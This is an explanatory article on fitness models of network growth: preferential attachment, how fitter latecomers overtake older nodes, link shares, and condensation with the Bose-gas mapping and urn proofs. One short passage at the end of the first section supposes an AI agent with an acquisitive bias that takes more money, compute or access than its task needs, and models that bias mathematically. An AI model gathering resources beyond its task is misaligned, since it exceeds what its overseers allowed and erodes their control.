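# Fitness models of network growth: when small intrinsic advantages lead to condensation

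## What is a fitness model of network growth?

A fitness model of network growth describes mathematically how a network gains members and connections when some members attract connections more readily than others. The physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási proposed the original version in 2001, with web pages, companies and scientific papers in mind. Each member has a fixed fitness and gains connections at a rate proportional to its fitness multiplied by the number of connections it already has. Differences in fitness therefore compound, and for some distributions of fitness, the fittest members hold a finite fraction of all connections however large the network grows, which physicists call condensation.

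A network consists of nodes connected by links. On the web, the nodes are pages and the links are hyperlinks; in the scientific literature, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Every link has two ends, so the degrees of all the nodes in a network of 10 links add up to 20.

### Growth when all nodes are equal

Fitness was added to a simpler model. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert examined a map of 325,729 web pages and a database of 212,250 film actors, in which two actors were linked if they had appeared in the same film. In both networks a few nodes had enormous degrees. The proportion of nodes with degree k fell roughly as 1/k^2.1 for the web and 1/k^2.3 for the actors, a slow decline called a power law. If links were placed purely at random, the proportion would fall far faster and hubs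 of that size would almost never occur.

Barabási and Albert's explanation combines growth with preferential attachment. At each step, a new node joins the network and links to m existing nodes. The chance that an existing node receives a link is proportional to its degree, so a node with 20 links is twice as likely to get the next one as a node with 10. They also tested each ingredient alone. Growth alone produced no large hubs, and preferential attachment on a fixed set of nodes eventually linked every node to every other.

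The idea is older than its present name. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) credits it to Derek de Solla Price, who studied citation patterns and called it cumulative advantage, and dates his version to 1965. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) places both versions in an older family of growth processes named after Yule and Herbert Simon.

A new web page's links can depend on the degrees of all other pages without anyone counting those degrees. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, points out that a very local rule is enough, in which a new node picks an existing node at random and links to one of its neighbours. A node with many links is a neighbour of many others, so this procedure finds it more often. A researcher who reads one paper and then cites something from its reference list is doing roughly this.

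With equal nodes the arithmetic is short, and Albert and Barabási, in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, set it out. After t steps the network has about mt links, hence 2mt link ends. A node of degree k has k of them, so each new link lands on it with chance k/(2mt). Each step brings m new links, so the node's degree grows by about k/(2t) per step. For a node that entered at step s with m links, the solution is

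k = m √(t/s)

Degree grows as the square root of network size. When the network becomes four times larger, every node already in it doubles its degree, and since all nodes follow the same curve, the ones that started earliest are ahead. Barabási and Albert tracked two nodes in a simulation, one that entered at step 5 and one at step 95. By the formula the older node has √19, or about 4.4, times the degree of the younger one, and that ratio never changes. (The formula describes the typical course. Luck, especially in the first few steps, moves individual nodes above or below it.)

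Strict proportionality is an assumption, though a fair one for some networks. In the measurements that Albert and Barabási review, a node's chance of gaining a link is roughly proportional to its degree in citation networks and the Internet. In networks of film actors and of neuroscience co-authors, it rises more slowly, as degree to the power 0.8.

A node's link share is the fraction of all link ends that belong to it, and a group's link share is the sum over its members. After t steps, the oldest node, from step 1, has degree m√t out of 2mt link ends, so its link share is 1/(2√t). That is 5% after 100 steps, 0.5% after 10,000 and 0.05% after a million. The node keeps gaining links and no other node catches up with it, but its link share tends to zero because the network grows a hundredfold in the time its degree grows tenfold.

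Papers define the share slightly differently. *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitnesses* (2018) also counts link ends, which it calls half-edges. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, divide a node's degree by the number of links, which doubles every share. If we count link ends, a node that received every new link would have a share of only about one half, because the other end of each link belongs to the new node that brought it.

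### The fitness rule

In the equal-node model age settles almost everything, and real networks plainly do not work that way. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, mention web pages that overtake much older sites within a short time, actors who build a large set of co-stars in a few years, and papers that collect far more citations than others of the same date. They put such differences down to some intrinsic quality (the content of a page, the talent of an actor) and call it fitness, f. Each new node receives a value of f at random from a fixed distribution and keeps it for good. The chance that node i gains a given new link is then

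fᵢkᵢ / (f₁k₁ + f₂k₂ + f₃k₃ + …)

where k is degree and the sum runs over all nodes already in the network. If every node has the same f, it cancels out and plain preferential attachment remains.

In the model, a node's fitness, f, never changes. Bianconi and Barabási acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an actor can stop acting and a research field can close down. Borgs and colleagues also require that the distribution of f have a finite upper limit, h.

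Only ratios of fitness matter. Doubling every f in the network doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so each node's chance of gaining the next link stays the same. It is therefore often easier to use relative fitness, g, which is a node's fitness divided by that of its ordinary rivals. A node with g = 1.05 is 5% more likely to gain the next link than an ordinary node of the same degree.

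One step of the rule can be worked out by hand in the simplest version of the model, where each new node brings a single link. Borgs and colleagues start with one node, A, which is linked to itself and so has degree 2. Node B enters and links to A, then node C enters and links to B. The degrees of A, B and C are now 3, 2 and 1. Suppose their fitnesses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so that the nodes with higher degree have lower fitness. Node D then arrives with its one link.

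| Node | Degree | f | f × degree | Chance of D's link | Chance if all f were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 40% | 50% |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33% | 33% |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 27% | 17% |

A is still the most likely to receive the new link because it already has three. C has twice A's fitness but a third of its degree, so C's chance is two thirds of A's.

Now suppose the link goes to C anyway. C's degree rises to 2 and its product to 1.6. D joins the network with degree 1 and, say, fitness 0.6, which adds 0.6 to the sum. The sum is now 4.4, so C's chance of receiving the next link is 36%, against 27% for A. C is now the most likely node to receive it, even though A still has more links. If D had linked to A instead, A's product would have risen to 1.6 and the sum to 4.0. A's chance would have stayed at exactly 40%, because the extra link would only have offset the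 effect of D's arrival.

The example also shows why the model is harder to analyse than it looks. With equal nodes, the denominator is the total degree, which is always 2mt. With fitness, it depends on the whole history of which nodes gained links, and in the example it was 4.4 after one outcome and 4.0 after another. Borgs and colleagues identify this dependence as the main complication. Their analysis came six years after the model appeared and was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous one. Published versions of the model differ in details such as the number of links per new node. Dereich and Ortgiese (2013), in *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness*, developed a method of proof that does not depend on the exact form of the attachment rule, which is some reassurance that the results do not depend on such details.

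### Contested links and the entry ratio

D's arrival added one link, which has two ends. One end belonged to D regardless of its fitness, so the existing nodes competed only for the other. In the general model, a new node adds m links and therefore 2m link ends. Of these, m belong to the new node, and the fitness rule distributes the other m among the existing nodes.

Contested links are the link ends that existing nodes compete for as the network grows. The entry ratio, r, is the number of link ends that new nodes have on arrival divided by the number of contested ones. In the original fitness model, r is always 1 because every link is added with one end at a new node and the other at an existing node.

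Other networks need not have that value of r. In *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks*, each new node arrives with n incoming links, and m further links go to nodes by preferential attachment. Only incoming links count in this model, so r = n/m, which can take any value. When r is small, new nodes start with few incoming links, and preferential attachment distributes most of the links added at each step.

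The entry ratio r sets how fast newcomers dilute existing nodes' shares of the links. In the earlier calculation for equal nodes, suppose each step adds m contested link ends and newcomers bring another rm. The total after t steps is m(1 + r)t, so a node's degree grows as t^(1/(1+r)) and its link share shrinks as t^(−r/(1+r)). At r = 1 this is the square-root law, and hundredfold network growth cuts the leader's share to a tenth. At r = 1/4 the same growth cuts it only to about two fifths. Among equal nodes, the share tends to zero for any positive r, but more slowly when r is smaller. Dilution stops only at r = 0, where newcomers arrive with no links and can never gain any because the attachment rule multiplies by degree.

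### What the fitness rule is not

"Fitness" has other meanings in network research, and two of them behave quite differently from f.

A fixed bonus adds a constant to a node's degree, whereas multiplicative fitness multiplies the degree by a constant. In both cases, the node's chance of a new link is proportional to the result. A bonus of 10 doubles that chance for a node with 10 links but raises it by only 1% for a node with 1,000, while a multiplier of 2 doubles it at both sizes. Ergün and Rodgers solved both cases in *Growing Random Networks with Fitness*. With added bonuses, the proportion of nodes with degree k falls as a power of k whose exponent is 2 plus the average bonus, whatever the size of a node's own bonus. With multiplied fitness, each level of fitness has its own exponent. An added constant can still matter early in a node's life. Albert and Barabási describe one, called initial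 attractiveness, without which a paper with no citations could never receive its first.

The other is a static network in which links depend only on fitness. Caldarelli, Capocci and colleagues, in *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment*, take a fixed number of nodes, give each a fitness, and link any two with a probability that depends on their two fitnesses. The model is meant for cases like e-mail, where a sender does not know how many correspondents the recipient already has. A fit node has many links from the outset, and those links do not help it gain more. In one version, two nodes are linked whenever their fitnesses add up to more than a threshold. Even when fitness follows an exponential distribution, the proportion of nodes with degree k then falls as 1/k². So a power law in a snapshot of a network does not prove that preferential attachment produced it, although,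 as *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* notes, people often read it that way.

### Two questions

A small difference in f can grow into a large difference in link share, because a 5% advantage applies to every contested link for as long as the network grows, and each link gained raises the chance of gaining the next. But new nodes keep arriving with links of their own, which dilutes the share of existing nodes, and some newcomers may be fitter still. Among equally fit nodes, this dilution is enough to reduce even the oldest node's share toward zero.

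An AI agent with a slight acquisitive bias has a lasting tendency to gain or keep somewhat more resources, such as money, computing time or access, than its task requires. If the extra it gains is proportional to what it already has, the bias resembles f, and the mathematics of fitness models may apply. If it gains the same small surplus each time, however much it already has, the bias is closer to a fixed bonus, which matters less as the agent's holdings grow.

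## How do fitter latecomers overtake older nodes, and how long does it take?

In the four-node example, the denominator of the fitness rule was 4.4 or 4.0, depending on where one link went. In a large network, these chance differences average out. After t steps there are 2mt link ends, and if the mix of fitnesses among them stabilizes, the sum of fitness times degree must also grow in proportion to t. Bianconi and Barabási instead assume that each node's degree grows as a power of network size, with an exponent that depends on its fitness, and derive the proportionality from that. Both arguments let us write the sum as Lmt, where L is a constant still to be found.

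### The growth law

Each step adds m contested links, and a node of fitness f and degree k wins on average a fraction fk/(Lmt) of them. Its degree therefore grows by fk/(Lt) per step. Among equal nodes the figure was k/(2t), so f/L has simply taken the place of 1/2. For a node that entered at step s, the solution is

k = m (t/s)^(f/L)

Each node now has its own growth exponent, f/L, which is proportional to its fitness f. The ratio of a fitter node's degree to a less fit node's degree therefore keeps increasing as the network grows.

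To find L, add up fitness times degree over all nodes and require the answer to be Lmt. Nodes of fitness f, entering one per step, would contribute Lmt × f/(L − f). Averaging over the fitness distribution and cancelling Lmt leaves

E[f/(L − f)] = 1

where E stands for the average over that distribution. The calculation only works if every exponent is below 1, so L has to be larger than the upper limit h. If every node has f = 1, the equation gives L = 2 and the square-root law returns.

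L is twice the average fitness per link end, because the sum is Lmt and there are 2mt link ends. A node grows faster than the square-root law if its fitness is above that average and more slowly if it is below. The average cannot exceed h, so L is at most 2h. L is also at least h, so the exponent of the fittest nodes lies between 1/2 and 1.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as L rises, so it has at most one solution. Viakhirev (2026), in *Structural properties of the implicit function defined by an integral self-consistency equation*, proves for a class of smooth distributions that a solution above the upper limit exists exactly when the left side exceeds 1 as L comes down towards that limit. Borgs and colleagues call this regime the fit-get-richer phase: fitter nodes grow faster, but the link share of every single node tends to zero. (Where no solution exists, condensation sets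 in.)

### Fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1

Bianconi and Barabási work out the case where f is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The equation becomes L ln(L/(L − 1)) = 2, which gives L ≈ 1.255. The fittest nodes grow as t^0.80 and a node of fitness 0.5 only as t^0.40. The break-even fitness is L/2, or about 0.63, so 63% of nodes grow more slowly than they would if all nodes were equally fit.

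They checked this in simulations where each new node added two links, tracking nodes of fitness 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and averaging over 20 runs. The degrees of all three grew as powers of network size, and the measured exponents agreed closely with f/1.255. By this formula, when the network grows a hundredfold, the three degrees grow by factors of about 3, 9 and 27. If all nodes were equally fit, every degree would grow tenfold.

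The degree distribution changes too. Among nodes of a single fitness, the proportion with degree k falls as 1/k^(1 + L/f). That exponent is 2.26 for the fittest nodes and 3.5 for nodes of fitness 0.5, so almost all the very large degrees belong to nodes near the top of the fitness range. Mixing all the fitness levels together gives

proportion with degree k ~ k^(−2.255) / ln k

The logarithm appears because the band of fitnesses that contributes gets narrower as k rises. Equal nodes give 1/k³, a much thinner tail.

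In a simulated network of a million nodes, the degrees followed this curve, except for a few nodes with more links than predicted. Bianconi and Barabási took these "super hubs" to be a generic feature of competitive systems. That claim seems too strong, because on a plot of raw counts, any finite sample from a power law ends in scattered single nodes that lie above the curve.

### The overtaking calculation

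Suppose a rival enters at step s, and a latecomer with an edge d (so g = 1 + d) enters when the network is c times as large. Let u be the factor by which the network grows after the latecomer's arrival, and x the rival's growth exponent. The rival's degree is then m(cu)^x and the latecomer's is mu^((1 + d)x). They are level when cu = u^(1 + d), which gives

u = c^(1/d)

The exponent x and L both drop out, so the overtaking size depends only on the latecomer's fitness advantage and the older node's head start, not on the fitness of the other nodes or the entry ratio.

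| Edge d | Further growth needed if the network has doubled since the rival entered | The same in doublings | Further growth needed if it has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 5 | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 | 10^10 times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 20 | 10^20 times |

If a node of fitness 0.6 joins when the network has 1,000 nodes and a node of fitness 0.9 joins when it has 2,000, the two will have the same number of links when the network reaches 8,000 nodes. The latecomer in this example is 50% fitter. If it were only 5% fitter, it would not catch up until the network had about 2 billion nodes.

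Suppose a latecomer's fitness is higher than an older node's by a fraction d. If the network doubled in size once before the latecomer arrived, the latecomer catches up after another 1/d doublings. If the head start was three doublings, it takes 3/d. With a 5% advantage, these come to 20 and 60 doublings.

How long this takes in years depends on how the network grows. Bianconi and Barabási describe the number of web pages as increasing exponentially, which means it doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every year, a latecomer with a 5% edge in fitness takes 20 years to overtake a rival one year older. If the network instead adds a fixed number of nodes per year, each doubling takes as long as the whole history before it. A latecomer from year 2 with the same edge then takes about two million years to overtake a rival from year 1.

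This is the typical course, but when a node's fitness advantage is small, luck matters more than the advantage. In *Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times*, Mailler, Mörters and Senkevich (2019) recast the model in continuous time, where each node's degree evolves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a node's degree is the growth law multiplied by a random factor that reflects how soon its first few links arrived. When each new node brings one link, this factor has an exponential distribution with mean 1. One node in ten therefore ends up with at most about a tenth of the average degree for its age and fitness, and one in ten with at least 2.3 times that average.

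This example applies the overtaking formula, with those factors included, to a 5% edge and a head start of one doubling, with both nodes growing roughly as the square root of network size. In about 41% of cases, the latecomer is ahead almost from the start because it drew the larger factor. The median required growth is the millionfold figure in the table. In a quarter of cases, the required growth exceeds 10^25, so in any real network the latecomer never catches up.

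### The link share of a fitter class

Luck largely averages out over a big group of nodes, so the share held by all the fitter nodes together is much more predictable. Suppose a proportion p of new nodes have relative fitness g and the rest have fitness 1. Borgs and colleagues and *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* reach the same result by different methods:

link share of the fitter class = (p/2) × L/(L − g)

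With two fitness levels the equation for L is a quadratic, L² − [2 + g + p(g − 1)]L + 2g = 0, and L is the larger root. The results when 1% of nodes belong to the fitter class are:

| Relative fitness g | L | Final link share of the fitter 1% | Average degree, relative to ordinary nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.001 | 1.05% | 1.05 |
| 1.2 | 2.005 | 1.25% | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.019 | 1.94% | 1.96 |
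| 2 | 2.147 | 7.3% | 7.8 |

A 5% edge yields only 1.05% because it compounds slowly and most nodes are young. Half of all nodes arrived during the network's last doubling, too recently for the difference between exponents of 0.525 and 0.500 to have had much effect. Even a fitter node that has been present while the network grew a millionfold has only about 1.4 times the degree of an ordinary node of the same age, and very few nodes are that old.

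For a rare class with g well below 2, the share is close to p/(2 − g). As g approaches 2 that expression blows up and the share climbs steeply. (In the original model, 2 is also the value above which a single strong node among equal rivals can hold a finite share.)

Shares approach these final values quickly when the edge is small but slowly when it is large. With g = 1.05, the remaining gap shrinks by about two thirds each time the network grows tenfold. With g = 2, a class that begins with 1% of link ends has about 4% after the network grows a thousandfold and still less than 6% after it grows a millionfold.

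The version in *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* also covers other entry ratios r. The factor 1/2 becomes r/(1 + r), and the right side of the equation for L becomes 1/r instead of 1. At r = 1/4, weaker dilution helps the 1% of nodes with a 5% edge only slightly, and they end with 1.25% of link ends.

### What the Pólya urn proof establishes

The derivation of the growth law assumed that the sum of fitness times degree approaches Lmt. Borgs and colleagues prove the share formula without that assumption by representing the network as a Pólya urn. In the classic version, an urn holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

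Borgs and colleagues let each colour stand for a fitness value and each ball for a link end. One step of network growth, with one link per new node, then has two parts:

1. Draw a ball with a chance proportional to its fitness, and return it with one more of the same colour. An existing node has gained a link.
2. Add one ball whose colour comes at random from the fitness distribution. This is the newcomer's own end of the link.

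An existing theorem shows that, for urns of this kind with any finite number of colours, the proportions of the colours converge to fixed values with probability 1. Those values come from the leading eigenvector of a matrix that contains the average effect of each draw. For this urn, the eigenvector gives the share formula, and its eigenvalue is L. The early history of a network therefore has no effect on the final share of a fitness class.

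With finitely many fitness values, a solution L above the highest value h always exists, because h/(L − h) grows without limit as L falls towards h. Such a network can never condense, even if its fittest nodes are a hundred times fitter than the rest. The fittest nodes may end up with nearly all the contested links, but those links are shared among an ever larger number of nodes.

Fitness distributions with infinitely many values are harder to analyse because little theory exists for urns with infinitely many colours. When the values form an increasing list, Borgs and colleagues compare the network with two simpler ones. One sets every fitness above a cut-off to zero, and the other sets it to h. For each fitness level below the cut-off, the true share lies between its shares in the two simpler networks, and these bounds tighten as the cut-off rises. For a continuous range, they divide the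 interval from 0 to h into thin slices and use a similar comparison.

### Why a single node's share still vanishes

A second urn, with one colour for each combination of fitness and degree up to some cap, gives the proportion of nodes with every degree. A counting argument then limits the largest node's share of the link ends. In the fit-get-richer phase with finitely many fitness values, nodes below a high enough cap hold all but, say, 1% of the link ends. The largest node's degree eventually exceeds the cap, so that node can hold at most about 1%. A higher cap lowers this limit to 0.1% or any other figure, so the largest node's share tends to zero. Albert and Barabási state the same conclusion for the fit-get-richer phase in general.

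Under the growth law, a node's degree grows as t^(f/L) and the number of link ends grows as t, so the node's share shrinks as t^(−(1 − f/L)). The share tends to zero, but it can stay large for longer than most networks last. With fitness spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fittest nodes keep 39% of their earlier share after the network grows a hundredfold, compared with 10% when all nodes are equal. The nodes with g = 2 in the 1% class keep 73%.

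The largest node can change as the network grows, and Mailler and colleagues track whichever node has the highest degree at each moment. For two broad families of fitness distributions, they prove that in the fit-get-richer phase this highest degree grows as t^(h/L), apart from factors that vary more slowly than any power of t. Because the exponent is below 1, the share of links held by whichever node is largest at the time tends to zero.

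They also describe the leading node, which is neither the oldest nor the fittest. The oldest nodes are too few to include an exceptionally fit one, and the fittest nodes arrive too late to catch up. A rough calculation for evenly spread fitness shows how these two effects balance. The best of the first b arrivals falls short of the maximum fitness by about 1/b, which lowers the logarithm of its degree by an amount proportional to (ln t)/b. Arriving as late as position b lowers it by an amount proportional to ln b. The total reduction is smallest when b = ln t, which is about 14 for a network of a million nodes and about 21 for a billion.

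The leader's position varies widely around that figure by chance, but in a network of a million nodes the leader is usually among the first few dozen to arrive, with a fitness about 7% below the maximum. When very fit nodes are rarer, the leader tends to arrive later. In Mailler and colleagues' example, its place in the order of arrival still grows more slowly than any power of network size.

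## When does a finite share of links condense on the fittest nodes?

The growth law needs a constant L, above the upper limit h, that solves E[f/(L − f)] = 1. The left side is largest at L = h. Call that value I:

I = E[f/(h − f)]

If I is above 1, a solution exists and the network is in the fit-get-richer phase. If I is below 1, the average is already too small at L = h, and raising L only shrinks it further. The equation then has no solution, and the network condenses. (At I = 1, L = h is itself a solution and nothing condenses.)

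### The missing links

Each term in the average, f/(L − f) times the proportion of newcomers with fitness f, is the fraction of all contested links that nodes of that fitness receive in the long run. The equation for L requires these fractions to add up to 1.

When I is below 1, L settles at h. If L stayed below h, nodes with f above L would have growth exponents above 1 and would end up with more links than the network contains. If L stayed above h, the fractions would add up to less than 1, and no node would grow fast enough to make up the difference.

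With L at h, the nodes at all fitness levels below h together win only a fraction I of the contested links. But every contested link goes to some node, so the remaining 1 − I must go to nodes whose fitness is closer to h than any level one cares to name. Contested links supply half of all link ends, so

condensed link share = (1 − I)/2

Borgs and colleagues give an argument for where these links go. At any moment, the network has some highest fitness, and nodes up to that fitness hold every link end. In the long run, nodes up to that same fitness, including later arrivals, hold at most a share (1 + I)/2 of link ends. The rest must go to fitter nodes, none of which has arrived yet. The same argument applies at every later moment, so the condensed share keeps moving to newer and fitter nodes. They call this the innovation-pays-off phase.

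*Degree Distributions in Recursive Trees with Fitnesses* (Iyer, 2020) shows that the gap also appears when nodes are sorted by degree instead of fitness. For every fixed degree, the share of link ends on nodes of that degree converges to a limit, but these limits sum to less than one. As the network grows, the missing share is on nodes whose degrees exceed any fixed number. Neither argument shows whether a single node holds much of the condensed share at any one time.

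### A family that can be worked by hand

Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 with density (a + 1)(1 − f)^a. At a = 0, fitness is spread evenly. The larger a is, the fewer nodes come near the top. The average of 1/(1 − f) is then

(a + 1) ∫ (1 − f)^(a − 1) df = (a + 1)/a

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Since f/(1 − f) is 1/(1 − f) minus 1, we get I = 1/a. The network condenses when a is above 1, which is the condition that Bianconi and Barabási give.

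| a | Average fitness | Newcomers with f above 0.9 | I | Contested links that condense | All link ends that condense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% | infinite | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 2 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1% | 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 1/2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.01% | 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1 in 100 billion | 1/10 | 90% | 45% |

The last column can never exceed 50%, because only half of all link ends are contested.

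The difference between the two regimes is easiest to see in how the share of links eventually held by nodes above a fitness cut-off changes as the cut-off rises.

| Cut-off | Even spread (a = 0): nodes above it | Their link share | a = 2: nodes above it | Their link share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.4% | 1 in a million | 25.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1 in a billion | 25.0% |

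When fitness is evenly spread, the fittest group's share of links shrinks roughly in proportion to the group's size. With a = 2, the share stops falling at a quarter. These are long-run values, and a network can take a very long time to reach them. A network of a million nodes contains on average one node with fitness above 0.99, so that group cannot have had much time to reach a quarter of the links.

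### Why very fit nodes must be rare

It may seem odd that condensation needs a shortage of fit nodes. The reason is that fit nodes compete with each other.

If L were equal to 1, nodes of fitness f would have an average degree of m/(1 − f), which is 10m at fitness 0.9, 100m at 0.99 and 1,000m at 0.999. When fitness is evenly spread, the slice from 0.99 to 0.999 has a tenth as many nodes as the slice from 0.9 to 0.99, but ten times the average degree. The same pattern continues toward fitness 1, so each of infinitely many slices would receive the same fraction of the contested links. Those fractions would add up to more than the whole, so L has to rise to 1.255, which limits the average degree of even the fittest nodes to about 4.9m.

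With a = 2, each slice has a thousandth as many nodes as the one before. Their average degree is still ten times higher, so the slice receives a hundredth as many links as the one before. The total across slices is now finite, and nodes at all fitness levels together can receive only half of the contested links, even when L is as low as possible.

Rarity at the top is not enough by itself, because the ordinary nodes also have to be weak. Borgs and colleagues work out I for the beta distributions, whose density is proportional to f^(α − 1)(1 − f)^(β − 1), and find

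I = α/(β − 1)

The case α = 1, β = 3 is the a = 2 distribution, with I = 1/2. Raising α to 3 leaves the rate at which the density thins out near the maximum fitness unchanged, but gives far more nodes middling fitness, so I rises to 3/2 and nothing condenses. For any fitness distribution, f/(h − f) rises ever more steeply with f, so I is at least as large as it would be if every node had the average fitness. The original model therefore condenses only if h is more than twice the average fitness.

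A network with finitely many fitness values never condenses, because some newcomers have fitness exactly h, which makes I infinite. Borgs and colleagues note that the same is true of an infinite list of values that includes h, and of any continuous density that is positive at h.

This rules out condensation only in the strict sense. If 0.01% of nodes are four times as fit as the rest, they eventually hold about 33% of all link ends. But their average degree settles at about 3,300 times the overall average, whereas in a condensing network the average degree grows without limit as we look at nodes in higher and higher ranges of fitness.

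An infinite list of fitness values can produce condensation if the values approach h without reaching it. In an example from Borgs and colleagues, the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. If their probabilities are in proportion to 1, 1/8, 1/27, 1/64 and so on, I is about 0.37, and about 32% of all link ends condense. If the list ends after the thousandth value, there is, strictly speaking, no condensation. In a network of a million nodes, however, the change would be undetectable, because only about one newcomer in 2.4 million would have drawn a value beyond the cut. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite size, so a finite network can look condensed when the theorem predicts no condensation, or look uncondensed when it does.

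### The mapping to a Bose gas

Bianconi and Barabási found the condensation condition by translating the network into a Bose gas, a gas of quantum particles in which any number can occupy the same energy level. At low temperature, a finite fraction of all the particles gathers on the lowest level, which physicists call Bose–Einstein condensation. With fitness scaled so that h = 1, the translation is as follows.

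1. Each node becomes an energy level. A node of fitness f has energy ε = −T ln f, where T plays the part of temperature. The highest possible fitness, 1, corresponds to energy 0, and lower fitness means higher energy. At T = 1, a node of fitness 0.9 has energy 0.11 and a node of fitness 0.5 has energy 0.69.
2. Each link end becomes a particle. A link between two nodes puts one particle on each of their levels. A newcomer adds one new level and 2m particles, of which m sit on its own level and m spread over the existing levels according to the fitness rule.
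3. L becomes the chemical potential, μ = −T ln L. In a gas, this is the quantity that adjusts until the numbers of particles on all levels add up to the right total. With evenly spread fitness and T = 1, it is −0.23.
4. The fraction f/(L − f) becomes 1/(e^((ε − μ)/T) − 1). This is the Bose formula for the average number of particles on a level of energy ε.

The equation for L then has the same form as the equation for the chemical potential μ of an ideal Bose gas. Just as L cannot fall below h, μ cannot rise above the lowest energy, which is 0 here. If the higher levels cannot hold all the particles even at μ = 0, the surplus collects in the lowest level. In the network, the surplus is the fraction 1 − I of the contested links.

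The occupation formula, the condition for condensation and the size of the condensed share all carry over from the gas to the network, but much of the physics does not. Bianconi and Barabási list some of the differences. Particles in a gas jump between levels until the gas reaches equilibrium, while a link end stays on its node permanently. A gas in a box has a fixed number of levels and particles, while a network keeps gaining both.

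A more important difference for interpreting the result is that the gas has an actual lowest level for the surplus to occupy. In a network with a continuous fitness distribution, no node ever has fitness exactly h, so the lowest level is always empty and new nodes keep occupying slightly lower levels than any before. Bianconi and Barabási nevertheless assumed that the surplus belongs to the single fittest node, which the equation does not justify. *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitnesses* distinguishes condensation on a single node from condensation shared among many.

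Temperature has no counterpart in a real network. Step 1 multiplies by T and step 4 divides by it, so it cancels for any given fitness distribution. Bianconi and Barabási call it a "dummy variable" in their preprint, and in the published version they describe it as a control parameter that is not necessary for the transition. It has meaning only if we fix the energies and then compute each fitness as e^(−ε/T). Lowering T then spreads the fitnesses apart. A node with energy 1 has fitness 0.37 at T = 1 and only 0.14 at T = 0.5, while the upper limit stays at 1.

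Bianconi and Barabási simulated networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes, averaging over 500, 100 and 30 runs respectively. They drew energies between 0 and 1 with density 2ε, and each new node brought two links. As T fell, the measured chemical potential changed sign abruptly, as expected at the transition. Below that temperature, the most connected node had about the same share of links at all three sizes. Above it, the share shrank as the network grew. Their formula gives only a lower bound for the critical temperature, T = 0.55. Evaluating the integral in full gives about 0.71. At that temperature, fitness ranges from about 0.25 to 1, so the fittest nodes are about four times as fit as the weakest, and slight differences in fitness are not enough to cause this transition.

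The condensation has a "completely classical nature", as Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes (2007) stress in *Critical phenomena in complex networks*. The Bose formula arises in a quantum gas because identical particles cannot be told apart, but in the network it comes from averaging the growth law over nodes of all ages, which is ordinary calculus. The gas analogy helps readers recognise the equation, but it is not evidence that networks behave like cold atoms. Albert and Barabási mention that Dorogovtsev and Mendes derived the condensation directly from the fitness model, without using the analogy. According to Fountoulakis and Iyer (2021), in *Condensation phenomena in preferential attachment trees with neighbourhood influence*, John Kingman had already studied a similar and simpler effect in a model of evolution.

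### What has a proof

Borgs and colleagues also used their urn method to prove the condensation result for networks where each new node adds one link and fitness has a continuous density that is positive between 0 and h. For any fitness cutoff below h, the share of links held by nodes below the cutoff converges with probability 1 to the value given by L = h, and nodes above the cutoff hold the rest in the limit.

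Their proof bounds each share from below and above. The lower bound comes from the urn with thin slices of fitness. For the upper bound, they compare the network with one in which newcomers above a cut-off just below h bring no link ends and never compete for links. Without that competition, the remaining nodes can only have more links. The altered network has a positive fitness density up to its new upper limit, so it is in the fit-get-richer phase, where the shares are already known. As the cut-off moves up to h, the two bounds meet. Borgs and colleagues leave open how quickly the links shift towards higher fitness and how they are distributed among the fittest nodes at a given time.

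That proof depends on details of the model, such as one link per newcomer. Dereich and Ortgiese replaced the details with three conditions:

- The number of links a node can expect to gain at each step is proportional to its fitness times one plus the number of links it has received.
- The variance of that number is at most a fixed multiple of its average.
- When one node gains more than expected, other nodes do not tend to gain more as well.

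In this version of the model, each new node can bring a fixed or random number of links, and fitness can follow any bounded distribution as long as nodes do not all have the same fitness. Condensation then follows from the same kind of condition, but the threshold depends on how many links new nodes bring.

Their method closes in on L by repeated correction. Suppose that each newcomer brings one link and we already know that L is at most h + x. This guarantees every fitness level a certain minimum of link ends. The rest can at worst sit at fitness h, and adding up fitness times degree on that assumption gives a better bound:

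L ≤ h + x E[f/(h + x − f)]

When a = 2, the average is always below 1/2, so each round cuts the excess over h by more than half, and L cannot be above h. With evenly spread fitness, the rounds stop making progress at 1.255, where the average equals 1. A similar argument shows that L cannot be below h, because any lower bound below h can be raised as long as some newcomers have fitness above it.

Physicists had expected that the fine details of the rule would not matter, and this result largely bears them out. It does still require attraction to be proportional to fitness times degree. Iyer proved what happens when that changes, using a rule in which a node's chance of the next link is proportional to

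fk + b

where k counts the links the node has gained since it arrived and b is a starting popularity, which may differ from node to node. The original model with one link per newcomer has b = f. Condensation now depends on whether E[b/(h − f)] is below 1, so a large enough starting popularity prevents it.

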